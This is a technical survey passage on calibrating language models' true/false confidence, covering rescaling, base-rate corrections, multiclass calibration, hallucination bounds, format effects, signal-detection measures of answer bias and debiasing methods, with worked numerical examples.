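The third column divides each number by 1.8. The fourth assumes the four judgements are independent and keeps only the cases in which exactly one candidate is true. This makes each candidate's probability proportional to its odds, P(True)/(1 − P(True)), which are 4 to 1 for A and 1.5 to 1 for B. Both methods preserve the order of the candidates, but A's probability is 0.44 under the first and 0.66 under the second. The judgements don't determine which method is right, so the choice between them is an assumption.

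Both methods also assume that the right answer is on the list, which is reasonable for a multiple-choice question. For an open-ended question, all four candidates may be wrong. A model would then be right to give each one a low P(True), but rescaling the scores to sum to one would hide this.

If the judgements are calibrated, the average P(True) over many statements equals the share of statements that are true. When each question has one right answer, the judgements for a question must therefore add up to one on average, though the total can be higher or lower on any one question. An average total of 1.8 across a whole test would prove bad calibration, because the P(True) values would be far too high overall, but a total of 1.8 on a single question would not.

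Rescaling can also damage scores that were well calibrated beforehand. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, tested this with four neural networks on two sets of small photographs, one with 10 categories and one with 100. They recalibrated the score for each category separately, with and without then dividing the scores by their total. The average calibration error per category was lower without the division in all eight comparisons. For one network on the 10-category set, recalibration reduced the error from 0.0046 to 0.0028, but adding the division raised it to 0.0050.

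The result was different when only the highest-scoring category was considered. The divided scores then had the lowest average error of the methods compared, again in all eight cases. That comparison did not include the undivided scores, so it doesn't show that dividing helped, but it is a reason not to treat rescaling as always harmful. A researcher has to rescale P(True) to get an entropy over answers, but can leave it alone when the only question is whether a particular candidate is right.

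### The base rate

P(True) can only be calibrated for a particular mix of true and false statements. Suppose a test contains 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, and the model gives a P(True) of 0.70 to 70 of the true ones and 30 of the false ones. That score is calibrated because 70 of those 100 statements are true.

Now suppose the test contains 1,600 true statements and 400 false ones, and the model scores each kind as before. It gives 0.70 to 7% of the true statements, which is 112, and to 3% of the false ones, which is 12. Of these 124 statements, 90% are true, so the score of 0.70 is now much too low.

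Bayes' rule gives the correction. If b is the old base rate, b′ the new one and p the calibrated score, the corrected score p′ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

For the example, the odds of 70 to 30 are multiplied by four:

| Share of statements that are true | Corrected score | Binary entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.37 | 0.95 bits |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.88 bits |
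| 80% | 0.90 | 0.46 bits |

The base rate alone can make one task look nearly twice as uncertain as another, even if the model separates true statements from false ones equally well in both. The correction keeps the order of the scores, so it leaves AUROC unchanged.

This also suggests why separate judgements might add up to more than one. Suppose the model that gave the scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 had been calibrated on a set in which half the statements were true. In a list of four candidates with one right answer, only a quarter are true. Correcting for this turns the scores into 0.57, 0.33, 0.13 and 0.04, which add up to 1.07 instead of 1.8. The scores are invented, so it is partly luck that the total is so close to one, but the correction lowers the total whenever fewer than half the statements are true. Without it, a model calibrated this way will accept too many candidates from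 a long list.

The correction works only if the model scores true and false statements the same way as before. This fails if the new test has wrong answers that are harder to recognise, because the model will then give high scores to more of the false statements. The correction is also difficult to apply when a model judges its own answers, because the base rate is then the model's accuracy, which the researcher may not know for a new task. Gupta and Ramdas likewise assume that the calibration and test data come from the same source, and warn that a large shift may call for recalibration.

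### Calibration with many possible answers

A forecast for a four-option question consists of four probabilities. In the strictest sense, it is calibrated if, among all questions with the same four probabilities, each option is right as often as its probability implies. Gupta and Ramdas note that this is infeasible to achieve or check with even four or five options. A check needs many questions for each possible forecast. If we round probabilities to the nearest tenth, there are 11 possible forecasts for two options, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten.

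Researchers therefore settle for weaker kinds of calibration. Gupta and Ramdas show that several common ones come down to sets of yes/no questions:

| Kind of calibration | Yes/no question | Forecasts that the check groups together |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Is the top answer right? | Those with the same top probability |
| Top-label | Is the top answer right? | Those with the same top probability and the same top answer |
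| Class-wise | Is option A right? (then B, C and so on) | Those with the same probability for that option |

Confidence calibration is the most popular form of calibration, but it can be badly misleading. In one example, a model tells half of its patients that they have disease 1 and the other half that they have disease 2, always with 0.6 confidence. The first diagnosis is right 20% of the time and the second is always right. The average accuracy is 60%, so the calibration error is zero, even though 0.6 is wrong for every patient. Checking each diagnosis separately gives an error of 0.4.

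A milder version occurred in a real image classifier. For predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average accuracy was close to average confidence. But the model was right only about 20% of the time when it predicted one category, and about 90% of the time for another. Few predictions were in this range, since about 92% had confidence above 0.9. Still, across the networks tested, the error was often two to three times as large when each category was checked separately.

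The same thing can happen with true/false judgements. Suppose a researcher defines confidence as the larger of P(True) and P(False), and a model with a bias towards True makes 100 True judgements and 100 False judgements, all with a confidence of 0.8. If 60 of the True judgements and all 100 of the False judgements are right, accuracy is 80% and the calibration looks perfect. Plotting the share of statements that are true against P(True), from 0 to 1, would reveal the bias, because only 60% of the statements with a P(True) of 0.8 are true, and none of those with a P(True) of 0.2 are.

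With free answers, the top answer is different for almost every question, so a researcher can't check calibration separately for each answer. A rough substitute is to group answers by type, since a P(True) of 0.6 might be too high for dates and too low for names.

Checking the calibration of the top answer also doesn't test the other probabilities. Suppose that on a set of questions a model gives its top answer 0.6, its second choice 0.3 and its third 0.1. If the top answer is right 60% of the time, the 0.6 is calibrated, and this can be true even if the third choice is right more often than the second. Someone who needs the model's second choice would have to check those probabilities too.

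Simple recalibration methods work well on yes/no questions. In histogram binning, a researcher uses questions with known answers to sort scores into bins of about equal size, then replaces each score with the share of right answers in its bin. Gupta and Ramdas prove that with at least k questions per bin, the expected calibration error is at most √(1/(2k)), whatever the data look like. This bound is 0.1 with 50 questions per bin and 0.01 with 5,000. All the data from a set of true/false statements can be used to fit one set of bins, whereas splitting data by category can increase the error. On the set with 100 categories, which had about 50 calibration images per category, binning each predicted category separately gave a higher average error than no recalibration.

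### Generating answers and classifying them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a link between a model's errors when generating answers and the errors of a yes/no classifier. They call the classification task "Is-It-Valid". Half of its examples are valid responses, drawn from the same distribution as the training text. The other half are wrong but plausible responses, chosen uniformly at random.

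The classifier comes straight from the generator. Let K be the smallest number of wrong responses that any prompt has. The classifier accepts a response if the generator's probability for it, given the prompt, is above 1/K, and rejects it otherwise. If V is the largest number of valid responses for any prompt, then

$$\text{generation error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{V}{K} - \delta$$

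Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's own output above the threshold and the share of training text above it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, gives the same bound.

For example, suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The classifier therefore rejects every date, which misclassifies all the valid examples and none of the errors, for a misclassification rate of one half. Since nothing is above the threshold, δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

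The proof looks at the two kinds of misclassification separately. For simplicity, suppose there is one prompt with K wrong responses.

1. A wrong response above the threshold adds 1/(2K) to the misclassification rate, because the wrong responses share half of the test equally. The generator produces this response with a probability above 1/K, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate.
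2. The classifier also rejects valid responses below the threshold. Valid responses make up half of the test, so twice this misclassification rate is the share of training text below the threshold. The generator puts the same share of its output there, give or take δ. Each valid response there has a probability of at most 1/K, so valid responses account for at most V/K of that output. The rest must be errors.

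The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains some, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher. The theorem is useful only when wrong responses far outnumber valid ones and δ is small. They argue that δ should be small after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If δ were large, the model could improve its predictions only by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down. Later training can make δ larger. They give the example of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

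For questions that have only two possible answers, the bound is empty. With one wrong answer, the threshold is 1, so the classifier rejects everything and is wrong half the time. The bound is then zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for questions with exactly one right answer and at least C options:

$$\text{generation error rate} \ge 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right) \times \text{lowest misclassification rate}$$

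The last term is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same type could reach with any fixed threshold. The factor is 1 for two options, 1.5 for four and 1.8 for ten, and δ no longer appears. One example is an old type of language model that uses only the previous two words. After "completely out of", such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", because the "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence. Its lowest possible misclassification rate is one half and the factor for two options is 1, so it must generate the wrong ending at least half the time.

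*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), reaches a related result without a classifier. The result concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as what someone had for lunch. A calibrated model should get such facts wrong at a rate close to the fraction of them that appear exactly once in its training data. The paper defines calibration over the facts in a text instead of its tokens, because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

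### What the theorem implies for asking a model

Kalai and colleagues write that generating valid outputs is harder than classifying them, and that any language model "implicitly" answers whether each response is valid. The classifier in their Is-It-Valid result only compares the probability of a response with a threshold, and nobody asks the model whether the response is valid. The result therefore does not prove that models can judge answers better than they can produce them.

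The theorem uses the probability of an answer given the question, such as "14 March" after "When was Einstein born?" P(True) is the probability of "True" after a prompt that already contains the date, and the theorem doesn't connect the two. A model could give the right date a probability of 0.99 and still output "True" for every proposed date. P(True) would then be useless, even though the classifier in the theorem would be excellent.

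The threshold is also very different from the usual cutoff of 0.5. Suppose a model gives the right birthday a probability of 0.02 and spreads the other 0.98 evenly over the 364 wrong dates. Each wrong date is then just below the threshold of 1/364 and the right one is well above it, so the classifier makes no mistakes, while the generator is wrong 98% of the time. This model is badly miscalibrated, with a δ of 0.98, but it shows that although many classification errors imply many generation errors, the reverse isn't true.

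### Whether P(True) matches the model's answers

The derivation of the loss used p₁ for both the probability that the model would give the candidate as its answer and the probability that it would judge the candidate to be true. These would be equal for an ideal reasoner who answers in proportion to its beliefs, but a real model computes them separately, and no theorem here guarantees that they are equal.

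Even good calibration wouldn't make them equal. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right:

| Score | Values | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.7 for all 100 | 70 of 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| P(True) | 0.9 for 50, 0.5 for 50 | 45 of 50, 25 of 50 | 0 | 0.74 |

Both scores are perfectly calibrated, but they disagree on every question. P(True) is more useful here because it partly separates right answers from wrong ones. The two rows could just as easily be swapped. A disagreement between the scores therefore doesn't show that either is miscalibrated, or which one is better.

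P(True) may differ from the probability of the answer in either direction. Seeing a candidate answer might help a model recognise it, even if the model would rarely have produced it. A bias towards True would change P(True) without changing the probability of the answer, and so would the higher confidence that models give to answers shown as their own. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers detected a model's false statements from its internal state, its token probabilities or its replies to further questions. They consider this consistent with their theorem, since a model whose only objective is to predict text would produce some false statements however capable it was. Researchers can only find out how closely P(True) follows a particular model's answer probabilities by measuring both.

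## Experiments that ask the same question in several formats

Keeping the question and changing only the format is a direct way to measure the format's effect. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues did this by replacing the last option with "none of the above" in MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with four options per question. Accuracy fell sharply. Calibration also got much worse, because even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option less often than it should have. Putting 20 worked examples in the prompt didn't help.

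On an ordinary multiple-choice question, a model only has to compare the options. It can sometimes succeed by picking the least wrong one, according to earlier research summarised in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. To choose "none of the above" correctly, it has to decide that every other option is wrong.

With true/false items, the model also judges one answer in isolation, but the results were much better. Kadavath and colleagues converted the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, into true/false items. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on them except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. This result encouraged them to have models judge their own answers.

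The wrong answers were chosen at random, though, which made the test easier. The result also pools all the tasks, so overconfidence on one could cancel underconfidence on another. And the models had been trained only to predict text, not yet to act as assistants.

### Arithmetic and deduction in three formats

In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways…* (2025), Song, Chakraborty and colleagues compared three formats on the same problems. They used 300 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, and 300 deduction problems from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. They added two irrelevant facts to each bAbI problem to make it harder. In late 2024, they tested five models, all far weaker than current ones.

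The short-answer version was just the question. The multiple-choice version had five options, the last of which was "Something else". The true/false version used the proposed-answer format: it added a line such as "Is the answer 18? True or False", once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. These are the shares of arithmetic problems for which each model's final answer was right:

| Model | Short answer | Multiple choice, answer listed | Multiple choice, "Something else" correct | True/false, True correct | True/false, False correct |
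|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 91.3% | 97.7% | 93.0% | 97.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.6% | 83.7% | 16.7% | 75.7% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3% | 77.3% | 19.0% | 73.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 58.7% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 98.3% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.0% | 10.7% | 5.3% | 47.7% | 37.0% |

The multiple-choice columns again show that models have trouble with "none of the above". Song and colleagues also had people check the models' written reasoning. When "Something else" was correct, GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80% of the problems but chose that option on only 17%. Models often picked the number closest to their own result instead. Changing the option's wording to "None of the above" raised GPT-3.5's score to 32%.

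When the right answer was on the list, three of the five models did better than on short answers, though only Gemma gained much. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports that options inflate accuracy on calculation problems too, since a model can work backwards from them or eliminate some. Its two formats differ in more than the options, however, because the version without them requires the model to write a working program. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found a similar gap on trivia. Llama 3 8B, before its assistant training, scored 59% on free answers and 80% on four-way choices. Part of that gap comes from the scoring program, which often marked correct free answers as wrong.

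In the true/false columns, Gemma was right on 98% of the true items and 10% of the false ones because it said True to almost everything. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 54%, barely above the 50% that guessing would give. It solved 59% of the same problems when asked for short answers, where guessing would get almost none right.

If Gemma had solved each problem and then compared its result with the proposed answer, its balanced accuracy would have been about 79%. It would have marked the right answer True whenever its own result was right, which was 59% of the time. It would have marked nearly all the wrong answers False, since even a mistaken result would rarely match them.

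GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B come close to this pattern. Their scores on true items are within four points of their short-answer scores, and they score higher on false items. So a higher score on false items doesn't necessarily mean that a model is biased toward answering "False", because a model that makes calculation errors will also reject too many right answers.

Gemma's written reasoning was correct for 46% of the false items, so on at least 36% of the false items it worked out the right answer and still said True. Song and colleagues noticed that models tended to pick a label before solving the problem, so they also tried the instruction "Solve the question first and choose True or False." This cut Gemma's gap between true and false items from 88 points to 13. When the prompt said "The answer of the question is" instead of asking "Is the answer", the same instruction only cut Gemma's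 gap from 70 points to 60. For Llama 3.2 1B, the instruction widened the gap from 11 points to 35.

The two small models also fail in different ways. Llama 3.2 1B scored below 50% on both types of true/false items and only 11% on multiple choice, although it reasoned correctly on 46% of the multiple-choice problems. The scoring program searched the output for the right word or option, so this model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

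On the deduction problems, GPT-3.5 was at the opposite extreme from Gemma. It was right on 93% of the false items but only 16% of the true ones, compared with 53% on short answers. If it had solved each problem first and then compared its answer with the statement, it would have scored about 53% on the true items, so it does seem to have a real bias towards False here. The paper's introduction says that models do better when True is correct, but the paper's breakdown of the results shows that this depends on the model and the task.

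Song and colleagues also replaced "True or False" with "Yes or No". GPT-3.5's accuracy on arithmetic items where the proposed answer was right fell from 76% to 49%, but stayed at 80% when the model had to solve the problem first. They don't give the matching figures for wrong proposed answers, so the drop could mean that the model answered No more often, without getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

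The comparison between true/false and multiple choice is less reliable than the others. The wrong multiple-choice options included numbers only 5% or 20% away from the right answer, while the wrong true/false answers were random numbers with the same number of digits, which a rough estimate would often rule out.

Large gaps between formats still occur in recent models. In *EduArt* (2026), a benchmark on art history, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 96.5% on multiple choice and 58.7% on true/false. But the two formats use different questions, and across all the models tested, true/false items were not significantly harder than multiple choice.

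### Separating ability from bias

Gemma's balanced accuracy was low, but this score doesn't separate poor ability from bias. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint sounds and lights, measures the two separately.

Suppose a model gives each statement a single score based on its evidence. True statements tend to get higher scores than false ones, but the two groups overlap. The model answers True whenever the score is above some threshold. Ability is the distance between the two groups, and bias is where the threshold lies. A model with a very low threshold answers True to nearly everything, even if the groups are far apart.

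We can estimate both from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of true statements that the model calls True, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of false statements that it calls True. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H) + z(FA)\big]$$

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The sensitivity d′ is zero for a model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones. The criterion c is zero for an unbiased model, negative for one biased towards answering True and positive for one biased towards answering False.

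For Gemma, H is 0.983 and FA is 0.90, if we count every wrong answer as the opposite word. Then z(H) is 2.13 and z(FA) is 1.28, so d′ is 0.85 and c is −1.70. The same calculation for the other models, leaving out Llama 3.2 1B because of its unusable answers, gives:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.2% | 3.41 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 86.2% | 2.53 | 0.57 |
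| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 1.73 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 7B | 54.2% | 0.85 | −1.70 |

Gemma has by far the strongest bias, but it also has the lowest sensitivity. Moving its threshold to the midpoint between the two groups would raise its balanced accuracy from 54% to about 66%, which is still well short of the 79% it could reach by solving the problems first.

These numbers are rough. Gemma missed only five of the 300 true items, and five more misses would cut its d′ from 0.85 to 0.55. The formulas also assume that the evidence is equally spread out for true and false statements. Cacioli tested a related assumption, using the probability of a model's trivia answers as the evidence, and found that this evidence was more spread out for right answers than for wrong ones in all 42 conditions. Finally, c measures how far a model leans toward one answer but not why, so GPT-3.5's value of 0.57 could come entirely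 from errors in arithmetic.

Cacioli also argues that expected calibration error mixes ability with bias. This is right in principle, though the main example is weak. Llama 3 8B had a lower calibration error than Mistral 7B (0.089 against 0.112) but also a lower sensitivity (1.39 against 1.97). However, Mistral's sensitivity fell to about 1.5 when Cacioli binned the data differently, and its AUROC was lower than Llama's (0.71 against 0.77).

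A bias towards one answer also can't explain every bad result. It shifts the threshold for all statements alike, so it can't make false statements look more convincing than true ones. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) uses this reasoning to study whether models can recognise AI-written German texts. Several models' answers often ranked the texts in the wrong order, which moving the threshold can't fix, even though a simple classifier could recover the right answer from the models' internal states.

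### Which answer do models favour?

People tend to agree with whatever a survey asks them. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether models do the same on nine tasks with legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral version of each question offered two labels, such as "Valid" or "Void" for a contract clause. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was valid.

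In English, all five models leaned toward No, whereas people lean toward Yes. GPT-4o chose the second label for 1,265 of the 3,394 questions when it saw both labels, but answered No to 2,145 when the question named only the first. Across the five models, this change increased the number of answers rejecting the first label by 31% to 203%. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

The counts fit a tendency to reject the suggested label better than they fit Braun's conclusion that models favour the word "No" whatever it means. Braun draws this conclusion because four of the five models also said No more often than this baseline when asked whether they disagreed. But No means "valid" in that version, so a consistent model would say No as often as it chose "Valid" in the neutral version. All five models said it less often. GPT-4o, for example, chose "Valid" 2,129 times but said No only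 1,476 times. The neutral version also always listed the same label first, so a preference for first options could explain part of the difference.

*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that models gave more negative judgements when they had to choose between two answers than when they used a continuous scale. However, a larger study shows that language models do not simply lean towards No.

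Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 yes/no questions about words such as "probably" and "might". For example, if a guest will probably come to a party, is it true that the guest might come? They define bias as accuracy on questions where Yes is correct minus accuracy where No is correct. By this measure, 15 models leaned towards Yes and 14 towards No. The direction even changed within one family of models:

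| Model | Accuracy when Yes is correct minus accuracy when No is correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | +0.84 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | −0.57 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | +0.28 |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | −0.39 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | −0.17 |

A researcher therefore has to measure the bias of each model and can't borrow a figure from a similar one.

Hasan and colleagues also report the lower of the two accuracies, which they call the competence floor. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, the value for random guessing. The smallest Qwen model got 55% of the questions right overall but had a floor of 0.095 because it nearly always said Yes. The floor is useful for spotting such models but harsh on stronger ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76% overall and had a floor of 0.57, partly because it did poorly on questions that began "Does it not follow that". Hasan and colleagues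 also turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, although having Gemma solve the problem first reduced its bias most.

When (A) stands for True and (B) for False, a model that favours True may be favouring either the word or the letter. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) separates the two by swapping the labels in a test of 1,218 statements about pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B chose True for 74% of the statements in the usual order and 98.5% in the reversed order, so it mainly favoured the word. LLaVA-NeXT-7B chose A for 79% and 85%, so it mainly favoured the letter, and only 36% of its True/False answers stayed the same after the swap. Averaging P(True) over both orders reduces the effect of a letter preference but not of a word preference.

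### Correcting the bias

The simplest correction measures a model's preference when there is nothing to judge. Hasan and colleagues describe how Zhao and colleagues introduced it in 2021. The researcher runs the usual prompt with an empty or meaningless text in place of the statement, records the probabilities of the labels, and divides these out of later answers. In terms of odds, this is

$$\text{corrected odds of True} = \frac{\text{odds of True for the statement}}{\text{odds of True for the empty input}}$$

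On a logarithmic scale, the division becomes a subtraction. Suppose a model gives the empty input a P(True) of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. Dividing each statement's odds by 4 changes scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60 to 0.83, 0.59 and 0.27, so the last statement changes from True to False. In signal detection terms, the correction moves the threshold but does not change the sensitivity.

Zhao and colleagues found large gains in accuracy with the models of that time. But the correction can't raise accuracy above what an ideal threshold would give, which is about 66% for Gemma on arithmetic. It also assumes the model has the same bias on an empty input as on a real statement. Later versions try to estimate the bias from something closer to real statements, such as words from the subject area or the model's average answer over a batch of test items.

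Using the batch average brings back the base-rate problem. Suppose 80% of the statements in a test are true and the model is perfectly calibrated, so its average P(True) is 0.80. If we treat that average as bias and divide it out, a score that should be 0.75 drops to 0.43. Using the batch average is safe only if we know what the average should be, as in a test with equal numbers of true and false statements.

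Corrections of this kind also require the model's token probabilities. *RBCorr* (2026), which presents a method for correcting response bias, notes in its limitations section that closed models don't provide them. Researchers can instead estimate the bias by sampling many answers, but this is less precise.

Adjusting the temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme, changes how confident the model is but not which answer it gives. Kadavath and colleagues found that their assistant-trained models looked badly calibrated, and that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. For a true/false judgement, that temperature turns a probability of 0.90 into 0.71 but leaves 0.50 unchanged, so a model that answers True to everything would still do so, with less confidence.

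Researchers could also tell the model how many of the statements are true. Laubrock did something similar in the study of AI-written texts by stating the share of texts in each class. Models without assistant training adjusted their answers too little, and most assistant-trained models adjusted them too much. An instruction like this can shift the threshold, but not by a reliable amount.

#### Asking for the negation too

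Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so their probabilities should add up to one. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) tests whether models follow this rule. A model that leans towards True will give both statements too high a probability, so it is possible to remove the bias without an empty input.

Suppose a model gives "The Denver Broncos represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50" a P(True) of 0.9 and its negation 0.6. The odds are 9 and 1.5. If the bias multiplies both by the same factor, it cancels when we divide one by the other, and we take the square root because the evidence counts once in each:

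$$\sqrt{\frac{9}{1.5}} \approx 2.45, \quad\text{which is a probability of } 0.71$$

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) cancels a preference for Yes or No in much the same way, by also asking each question in a logically reversed form and taking a geometric mean. Simpler formulas give different results. If a statement scores 0.9 and its negation scores 0.6, averaging 0.9 with 1 − 0.6 gives 0.65, and dividing 0.9 by the sum of the two scores gives 0.60. With all three formulas, the statement comes out more likely true than false, but a researcher comparing uncertainty across tasks has to use the same one throughout.

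How far the probabilities for a pair of questions are from adding up to one depends on the model and on how one reads its answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested 480 pairs. For Qwen3.8-27B, the first-token probabilities missed a total of one by 0.29 on average, and by more than 0.1 in two-thirds of the pairs. A system called Jev missed by only 0.06. Qwen's totals were mostly too low, by 0.26 on average, which means it leaned towards No. But when it wrote its probability out as a number, the totals were slightly too high, so a single correction wouldn't fit both formats even for one model on one set of questions.

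*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out that a model can pass the test without being calibrated. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to every false statement and 0.1 to its negation passes perfectly, even though it is always wrong.

The correction also relies on the model understanding the negation. If the model overlooks the word "not" and gives both versions 0.9, the corrected score is 0.5, even if it knows the answer. Laubrock found this kind of problem in several models without assistant training. A classifier could read the truth of negated statements from these models' internal states almost perfectly, but the models' answers didn't reflect it. In this case, assistant training fixed the answers.

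Wording matters for the stronger models too. In the study by Hasan and colleagues, average accuracy was 71% for questions that began "Is it true that" and 58% for those that began "Is it false that". Accuracy was 52% for questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 34% for those with "not correct" or "not valid", a gap that reached 61 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. One likely reason is that "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement. "Is it false that" is therefore a safer way to ask for the negation than adding "not".

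### Judging options one at a time or in pairs

A researcher can ask a model a true/false question about each option instead of showing it all the options at once. Hu and Liu (2025), in *Binary Verification for Zero-Shot Vision*, tried this with models that read both images and text. In one test, the model has to find the object described by a phrase such as "the red mug on the left". A separate program draws boxes around possible objects. In the multiple-choice version, the model sees all the boxes and picks one, while in the true/false version it sees one box at a time and says whether the object matches the phrase.

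Nothing guarantees that the model will say True exactly once, so Hu and Liu need rules for the other cases. If it says True to one box, that box is the answer. If it says True to several, they give it a multiple-choice question with only those boxes. If it says True to none, they return to the original multiple-choice question. For GPT-4o, the results were:

| Boxes judged true | How often | Accuracy | Accuracy of plain multiple choice on the same items |
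|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41.0% | 80.8% | 72.4% |
| Several | 45.5% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| None | 11.0% | 54.8% | 54.8% |

In the remaining 2.5% of cases, no box was right. Overall accuracy rose from 62.1% to 71.7%, and about two-thirds of the gain came from the cases with several True answers. In those cases, the true/false questions cut the average number of boxes from 7.0 to 4.2 but didn't identify the answer. Asking more questions wasn't enough by itself, since repeating the multiple-choice question three times and taking a majority vote gave only 63.6%.

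Some of this gain may be specific to images, where many overlapping boxes are hard to read. But GPT-4o also improved from 78.3% to 84.5% on questions about directions on a map, with just four compass directions as options.

Hu and Liu also tried telling the model to answer False if it was uncertain. They used a jigsaw test in which the model had to choose between two pieces or say that neither fitted. Accuracy was 51.6% with multiple choice, 52.8% with ordinary true/false questions and 56.8% with the added instruction. The instruction is another way to move the threshold, but a crude one, since Hu and Liu found that its effect was closer to all-or-nothing than gradual.

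Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, compared separate true/false judgements with paired judgements. Their questions have compound options. For example, the options for a question about what to write with on a whiteboard could include "a marker and chalk" and "a marker and a dry-erase pen". The model judges each simple answer only once, even if it appears in several options. In the paired version, the model chooses in a single prompt whether it is more plausible that chalk is (A) or is not (B) something you would use. In the separate version, the model judges each of these two claims as true or false in its own prompt, and Junias and Pacheco divide P(True) for the first claim by the sum of P(True) for both.

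These are the scores on reading-comprehension questions. The measure is macro-F1, which here is almost the same as accuracy:

| Model | Paired | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.2 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 72.5 | 67.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 | 66.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 79.8 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 84.0 |

On commonsense questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.8 with pairs and 73.9 with separate judgements, while the 70B model scored 77.8 and 78.2. Pairs help the smaller Llama models, but the advantage disappears or reverses for the largest one. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Ministral 8B did about equally well with both formats.

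Pairing forces the two probabilities to add up to one and avoids any bias toward the word "True". But the positive claim was always option A, so a model biased toward the letter A would accept too many answers. Swapping the order in half of the prompts would have been a simple safeguard.

True/false judgements can contradict the fact that exactly one option is right. Junias and Pacheco accepted every simple answer with a paired score above 0.5, then worked out which options were valid. In 58% of the commonsense questions and 65% of the reading questions, either no option or more than one was valid. They settled these cases with a solver, a program that searches for the set of true/false labels that best fits the scores while making exactly one option valid.

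Suppose the scores are 0.9 for a marker, 0.8 for a dry-erase pen and 0.6 for chalk. All three exceed 0.5, so both of the options above seem valid. To leave only one, the solver has to mark something as false. Rejecting chalk lowers its support from 0.6 to 0.4, a loss of 0.2, while rejecting the pen would lose 0.6. The solver therefore rejects chalk and chooses "a marker and a dry-erase pen".

The solver raised the score from 72.2 to 75.8 on the commonsense questions and from 69.7 to 72.2 on the reading questions, compared with the better of two methods that scored each option separately. For an ordinary list with one right answer and no compound options, it would pick the option with the highest score. It always returns an answer, so its output doesn't show when the model gave every option a low score.

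Junias and Pacheco also corrected the scores before passing them to the solver, using Platt scaling, which shifts and stretches the log-odds to fit examples with known answers. On the reading questions, this cut the Brier score of the simple judgements from 0.190 to 0.149. The final score rose by only 3 points overall, but by 9.5 points on questions whose options mixed "and", "or" and "neither/nor". On those questions, a model that accepts too many answers favours the "and" and "or" options over the "neither/nor" ones, whereas if all the options use "and", it favours them about equally and much of the bias cancels out.

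## How well true/false confidence separates right from wrong answers

When a model judges its own answers, P(True) is useful only if it tends to be lower when the answer is wrong. Researchers test this on benchmarks, where they can mark every answer right or wrong. They usually score other measures of confidence on the same data, because some of these take less compute than asking the model a second question. Most of the results below are AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

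### The first tests of P(True)

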